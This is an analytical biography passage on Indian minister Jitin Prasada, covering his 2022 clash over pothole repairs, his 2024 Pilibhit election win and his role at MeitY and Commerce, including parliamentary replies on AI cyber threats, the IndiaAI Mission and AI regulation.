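Prasada and Bhooshan clashed again that autumn, over potholes. On 6 October 2022 Adityanath ordered the repair of every road in the state by 15 November. Prasada held a review on 28 October with his senior engineers, including the superintending engineers in charge of all 18 divisions. ThePrint's *After PWD transfer debacle, now UP minister Prasada rebukes top official* (2022) describes what he demanded:

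- approval of the money for all pothole work by 31 October
- submission by the same date of approvals for special repairs costing more than 40 lakh rupees (4 million)
- a progress report to his office by 5 p.m. every day
- screens at headquarters showing the progress of approvals in each zone

On 1 November he wrote to Bhooshan that he had still not received the details, accused him of "supervisory laxity" and demanded an explanation by that evening. He sent a copy to the chief minister's office. Bhooshan had left the review early, apparently for a meeting at that office.

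The letter shows that Prasada was pressing for results but had limited control. Two weeks before the deadline, he could not get a progress report from his own department's top civil servant. The engineers' association also complained about Bhooshan, saying that his office was holding up about 120 promotions, 87 of them to executive engineer. Neither complaint is strong evidence about the state of the roads. Assessing that would require figures for the length of road repaired, compared with the damage from the rains and the work of earlier ministers.

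### Replacing Varun Gandhi

In March 2024 the BJP chose Prasada for Pilibhit, a largely rural constituency near the border with Nepal. Maneka Gandhi or her son Varun had held the seat since 1996, winning seven elections in a row. They belong to a branch of the Gandhi family estranged from Sonia and Varun's cousin Rahul. Maneka first won Pilibhit in 1989 for the Janata Dal, a centre-left party, and lost it in 1991. Two of the seven later wins were hers as an independent, before she joined the BJP.

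Varun Gandhi had criticised his own party over inflation, jobs, health and its treatment of protesting farmers, so his removal was no surprise, according to The Week's *Varun Gandhi pens note for people of Pilibhit*. The party still nominated his mother in Sultanpur, the seat she then held, which suggests its quarrel was with him rather than the family. She lost the Sultanpur election.

Some speculated that Gandhi would run as an independent, which could have split the BJP vote. Prasada filed his papers on 27 March, the last day for nominations, and Gandhi did not file. The next day Gandhi published a letter promising to serve the people of Pilibhit "if not as an MP, then at least as a son". He stayed away from the campaign.

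Prasada had no comparable history in the constituency and ran on the prime minister's record. According to NDTV, he often called himself Modi's *doot*, or messenger. ThePrint's *Fielded in place of Varun, BJP’s Jitin Prasada leads* reports that Modi held a rally in Pilibhit and Adityanath campaigned there extensively. Prasada's main opponent was Bhagwat Saran Gangwar of the Samajwadi Party, who had won five state assembly elections in neighbouring Bareilly district and had Congress's support.

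### The result

Prasada won by 164,935 votes, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Parliamentary Constituencies* (2024).

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BJP candidate | Varun Gandhi | Jitin Prasada |
| BJP | 704,549 (59.38%) | 607,158 (52.30%) |
| Samajwadi Party | 448,922 (37.83%) | 442,223 (38.09%) |
| Bahujan Samaj Party | No candidate | 89,697 (7.73%) |
| BJP margin | 255,627 | 164,935 |
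| Turnout | 67.41% | 63.11% |

In Pilibhit, the BJP won 97,391 fewer votes than in 2019, and its vote share fell by 7.08 percentage points. The change of candidate may not explain this, because the party did badly across Uttar Pradesh. Its share of the state's vote fell from about 50% to about 41%, and its seats from 62 to 33. Part of the drop in share came from contesting 75 seats instead of 78 and leaving the rest to allies. After a rough adjustment for this, the party's share fell by an average of about seven points in the seats it contested, almost the same as in Pilibhit.

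The BJP's losses in the state included Prasada's old constituency of Dhaurahra and neighbouring Kheri. Pilibhit had been a safer seat, and Prasada still won it by 14 points despite a fall of seven points.

The opposition had also changed since 2019, when the Bahujan Samaj Party was allied with the Samajwadi Party. This time the Bahujan Samaj Party ran Anis Ahmed Khan, who had contested the seat several times before. The Samajwadi share of the vote still held steady, which suggests that Gangwar attracted enough new voters, some probably from the BJP, to replace any he lost to Khan, though constituency totals cannot confirm this.

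Gandhi's 2019 share was also unusually high. The BJP had won Pilibhit with 50.09% in 2009, when he was the candidate, and with 52.06% in 2014, when Maneka Gandhi was. Prasada's 52.30% was similar to those two results.

The BJP could evidently hold Pilibhit without the Gandhis. The result is weaker evidence that Prasada had a personal following, because the party's two most prominent campaigners supported him and he did about as well as an average BJP candidate would have. He left the state cabinet on 8 June 2024 and joined the Union government the next day.

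## Minister of State for Commerce and for Electronics and IT, from 2024

President Droupadi Murmu swore Prasada in as a Minister of State on 9 June 2024, with the rest of Narendra Modi's third government. He had last held Union office ten years earlier, under Congress. Modi gave him posts in both the Ministry of Commerce and Industry and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY).

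At MeitY, Prasada replaced Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a technology entrepreneur who had just lost a Lok Sabha election in Kerala. At Commerce, he replaced Anupriya Patel, who leads a small party allied with the BJP in Uttar Pradesh. Patel had shared the junior minister's work there with Som Parkash, while Prasada took it on alone. His senior ministers, Piyush Goyal at Commerce and Ashwini Vaishnaw at MeitY, were already in place. Goyal had attended the ceremony when Prasada joined the BJP.

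Prasada took charge at MeitY on 11 June. He said the ministry was very important in a technological era, especially for young people, and thanked Modi for the chance to advance the government's agenda on digital transformation, according to ThePrint's *Jitin Prasada takes charge as MoS IT*. He announced no plans of his own that day.

### Who decides at MeitY

As a junior minister, Prasada can decide only what Vaishnaw delegates to him. MeitY does not seem to have published how the two ministers divide their work, so it is unclear which decisions, if any, Prasada can make.

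Public announcements are the next best evidence, and they point to Vaishnaw. On 17–19 September 2026, at the SEMICON India semiconductor conference in New Delhi, Modi gave the opening address and Vaishnaw explained how the government would carry out Semicon 2.0, the second phase of its support for chip-making. The official summaries in Digital India's *Press Releases* mention Vaishnaw repeatedly but never Prasada.

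Junior rank alone does not explain this, because Chandrasekhar held the same rank under the same senior minister and was one of the government's main voices on technology. In March 2024 MeitY advised platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and Chandrasekhar publicly explained that the advice was meant for large platforms. The ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. Prasada has had no comparable role in a policy dispute. Vaishnaw may have delegated less to him, or Prasada may prefer a lower profile.

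### Written replies as evidence

Most of Prasada's recorded statements on AI are replies to questions in Parliament. A member normally submits a question at least 15 days in advance. Officials in the responsible division of the ministry draft an answer, their superiors check it, and the minister approves it. Most questions are "unstarred" and get only a written answer. A "starred" question is listed for an oral answer, and members can ask follow-up questions.

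On 26 July 2024 Prasada took a starred question in the Rajya Sabha, the indirectly elected upper house, about the need for a new national cybersecurity policy. Answers to starred questions usually start as prepared texts, and the official record, Rajya Sabha's *Need for a new national cybersecurity policy* (2024), shows that his answer referred members to a statement laid on the table. The statement committed the government to an internet that is "Open, Safe, Trusted and Accountable".

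Later replies use almost the same words. In Press Information Bureau's *Government’s initiatives to strengthen security of cyber ecosystem* (2025), a reply of 17 December 2025 on ransomware and cross-border cybercrime refers to "safe, trusted, and accountable cyberspace". A reply of July 2026 refers to "open, safe, trusted and accountable cyberspace". Officials presumably reuse such wording from one draft to the next.

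A written reply is good evidence of the ministry's position on a given date, because the minister is answerable to Parliament for its accuracy and parliamentary committees track the promises ministers make in replies. It is weak evidence of Prasada's own views, since he would present the same text even if he disagreed with parts of it.

News reports tend to obscure whether a statement came from Prasada or from his ministry. On 30 July 2026 the news agency ANI issued two reports of the same material on AI and cyber attacks. *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026), published by Webindia123, puts the text in quotation marks and adds "Prasada said". *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026), published by ANI, attributes nearly identical sentences to the ministry.

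### The reply on AI-enabled cyber threats, July 2026

Prasada gave this reply in the Lok Sabha, probably on Wednesday 29 July. Each ministry answers questions on fixed days, and he gave another MeitY reply there that day. ANI's accounts do not include the question or name the member who asked it, so it is hard to judge how directly he answered.

The reply began with the dangers of AI in cyberattacks. AI can automate the search for weak points in a network, speed up attacks on known flaws and help criminals steal passwords. It can also make phishing (tricking people into handing over information) more convincing, in many languages. These uses make attacks cheaper and harder to detect.

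Nearly all the measures that followed were the work of CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, which is the national agency for responding to cyber incidents. According to Webindia123, it uses AI to detect malicious websites and phishing, tests public-facing systems for weaknesses in an isolated environment, and runs an automated platform that sends organisations alerts tailored to them. The dated measures were:

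| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | White paper with Mastercard on attacks against the interfaces that connect software |
| September 2024 | Certificate for security professionals who protect AI systems |
| November 2024 | Advisory on deepfakes |
| February 2025 | Co-signature of a French-led report on AI risk; guidelines for smart cities |
| March 2025 | Advisory on responsible use of generative AI |
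| July 2025 | Technical guidelines |
| April 2026 | Advisory on cyber risks from frontier AI, the most capable models |
| May 2026 | Blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks on software flaws |
| June 2026 | Guidelines requiring equipment makers and technology providers to use AI-assisted security testing, monitoring and patching |
| June–July 2026 | Ten exercises on frontier AI threats |

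The certificate had already appeared in the reply of 17 December 2025, which LatestLY attributes to Prasada, and the alert platform in a MeitY reply of 7 February 2025 published by the Rajya Sabha (2025). The measures from April 2026 onwards were new and suggest that CERT-In had begun to treat the most capable AI models as a separate problem. The June guidelines matter most because they place requirements on companies, rather than only making recommendations as an advisory does.

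The reply mostly described activity and included little about results. The ten exercises involved 1,470 people from 345 organisations, or about four from each. That is a reasonable start for training security teams, but the figures do not show what weaknesses the exercises exposed or whether anyone fixed them. ANI's accounts also mention no penalty for companies that ignore the June guidelines.

The largest gap is the number of attacks that use AI. Prasada said in another reply, reported in NewsMobile's *Govt Lists Measures To Counter AI-Driven Cyberattacks In Rajya Sabha*, that CERT-In does not classify incidents by whether they use AI. The government therefore cannot use its own incident counts to show how fast the threat is growing or whether its measures are reducing it.

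The general counts are no substitute. CERT-In recorded 1,592,917 incidents in 2023 and 2,041,360 in 2024, according to the February 2025 reply, a rise of 28%. NewsMobile reports that incidents at private organisations fell from 1,388,073 to 731,988 over the same period. If both series are right, incidents outside the private sector rose more than sixfold in a year, which looks more like a change in reporting or classification than in attackers' behaviour.

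Prasada gave the Rajya Sabha more recent figures for banks and healthcare organisations, which had 604,588 incidents in 2025 and 367,462 in the first half of 2026, Outlook Money reports. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about a fifth higher than in 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but better detection may have too.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission is the Union government's programme to fund computing power, data, models and skills for AI in India. The cabinet approved it in March 2024, three months before Prasada took office, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (104 billion rupees) over five years.

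Prasada's role has been to report on the Mission's progress. On 29 July 2026 he told the Lok Sabha that the government had approved 58 AI centres of excellence and 543 data and AI labs, and that the Mission had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, according to Webindia123's *Centre has approved 58 AI Centres of Excellence* (2026).

Vaishnaw had given Parliament overlapping figures a week earlier. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission: 20 Indigenous AI Models Selected* (2026), the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian-built AI models, supported 237 projects with subsidised computing, and approved the same 58 centres. Vaishnaw said 27 labs had been established, which is only about 5% of those approved if he was counting the same kind of lab as Prasada.

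The computing support totaled 9.3 million hours on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, enough to run 100 chips for 16 days. The amount probably varied widely between projects, because training a large model takes far more computing than most research projects.

An ANI report of 6 August, *IndiaAI Mission: 20 Indigenous Models, 237 Projects Backed* (2026), repeats the totals for models, projects and computing hours. It describes 12 of the 20 models as multimodal, meaning they handle images or sound as well as text, whereas the July report calls them language models. The two ministers evidently drew on the same departmental figures, and neither set of figures shows a view of the Mission particular to Prasada.

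### Deepfakes

In his replies, Prasada treats deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI) mainly as a technical problem. In December 2025 he told the Rajya Sabha that the government was paying leading institutions, including the Indian Institutes of Technology, to develop detection tools. In the July 2026 reply he also mentioned CERT-In's advisory of November 2024.

Another approach is to label artificial content so that viewers don't have to detect it. MeitY proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated content in October 2025 and added them to its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Prasada does not appear to have made a notable statement on the requirement. His replies on detection don't show whether he supports it, since a minister could support research into detection and still have doubts about making platforms label content.

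### Whether India needs an AI law

His best-known statement on this question is already out of date. According to a Press Information Bureau backgrounder, MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, after a committee it set up in July reviewed existing laws and developments abroad. The Press Information Bureau's release on the launch (2025) highlights remarks by Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, and S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant.

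Prasada presented the guidelines to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December. He said in his reply that, under the guidelines, a new "horizontal" AI law covering every sector was not necessary "at this stage". India would rely on existing laws, such as the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and on sectoral regulators.

The government published the reply under a bolder headline, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). According to the same release, the guidelines create no new statutory system of independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Any restriction on a high-risk system therefore has to come from an existing law or regulator. That can work in a closely supervised industry such as banking, but it offers less protection where no regulator has clear responsibility.

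Ten months later Vaishnaw changed course. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 he said it was time to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he wanted it to focus on safety, including deepfakes, and on skills. He also said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", much the same term as in Prasada's December reply.

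On 23 October he went further and said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*. He did not explain why the government had changed its position.

The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason for the consultation paper's delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December.

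Vaishnaw announced the change of policy, chose its priorities and set the deadline. Prasada had stated the earlier position to Parliament, but he was describing guidelines that a committee had drafted. His December reply therefore does not prove that he personally opposed an AI law, or that Vaishnaw's announcement was a defeat for him. The words "at this stage" had also left the government room to reconsider.

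He may have spoken more freely in speeches or in answers to follow-up questions. None of the statements on AI described here is clearly in his own words, not even those that news agencies put in quotation marks.

### Trade and representation abroad

Prasada's work at Commerce has the same division between representing a policy and making it. One example is India's attempt to revise its goods-trade agreement with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In September 2024, he represented India at a meeting with ASEAN's economic ministers in Vientiane, Laos, where the review of the agreement was a main subject.

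The agreement took effect in 2010 and lowered tariffs on both sides. India's trade deficit with ASEAN then grew from about $5 billion in 2010–11 to about $44 billion in 2022–23, and Indian officials came to see the terms as unfavourable. They also worried about rules of origin, which determine whether a product counts as Southeast Asian. If the rules are loose, a Chinese manufacturer can send goods through an ASEAN country and pay the lower tariff.

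The two sides had agreed to aim to finish the talks in 2025. A joint committee of officials negotiated the details, while the ministers reviewed progress and gave political direction. Prasada helped give that direction by attending in Vientiane, but any concession on tariffs would have needed approval from someone more senior.

Goyal has handled the most prominent negotiations himself. When newspapers speculated about a cabinet reshuffle in August 2026, The Week's *Cabinet reshuffle* (2026) predicted that he would stay because of his crucial role in the trade agreement with the United States.

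Prasada travelled to Morocco the same month. On 1–2 September he led India's delegation to the G20 Innovation Ministers' Meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, held under the United States' 2026 presidency of the group. Leading a delegation carries more responsibility than the airport receptions of his Congress years, because the leader speaks for the country. But governments normally settle their positions before such meetings, so the role does not show that he shaped India's innovation policy.

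### Reshuffle speculation

Prasada appears to have kept both posts into early December 2026, despite much speculation about a government reshuffle. On 19 November, the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) reported that a reshuffle might come at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It linked the speculation to a review of ministers' performance and to the coming state elections in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh.

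On 30 November B. L. Verma, another Minister of State from Uttar Pradesh, resigned. The BJP gave no reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Union minister of state BL Verma resigns from council of ministers* (2026). His resignation is not by itself evidence about Prasada's position.

The Uttar Pradesh election could help or hurt Prasada. The BJP has reason not to drop a Brahmin minister from the state just before the vote. But The Week also named Brajesh Pathak, the state's deputy chief minister, as a leading candidate for a Union post. Pathak is a Brahmin too, so his promotion would make Prasada less important to the government's caste balance.
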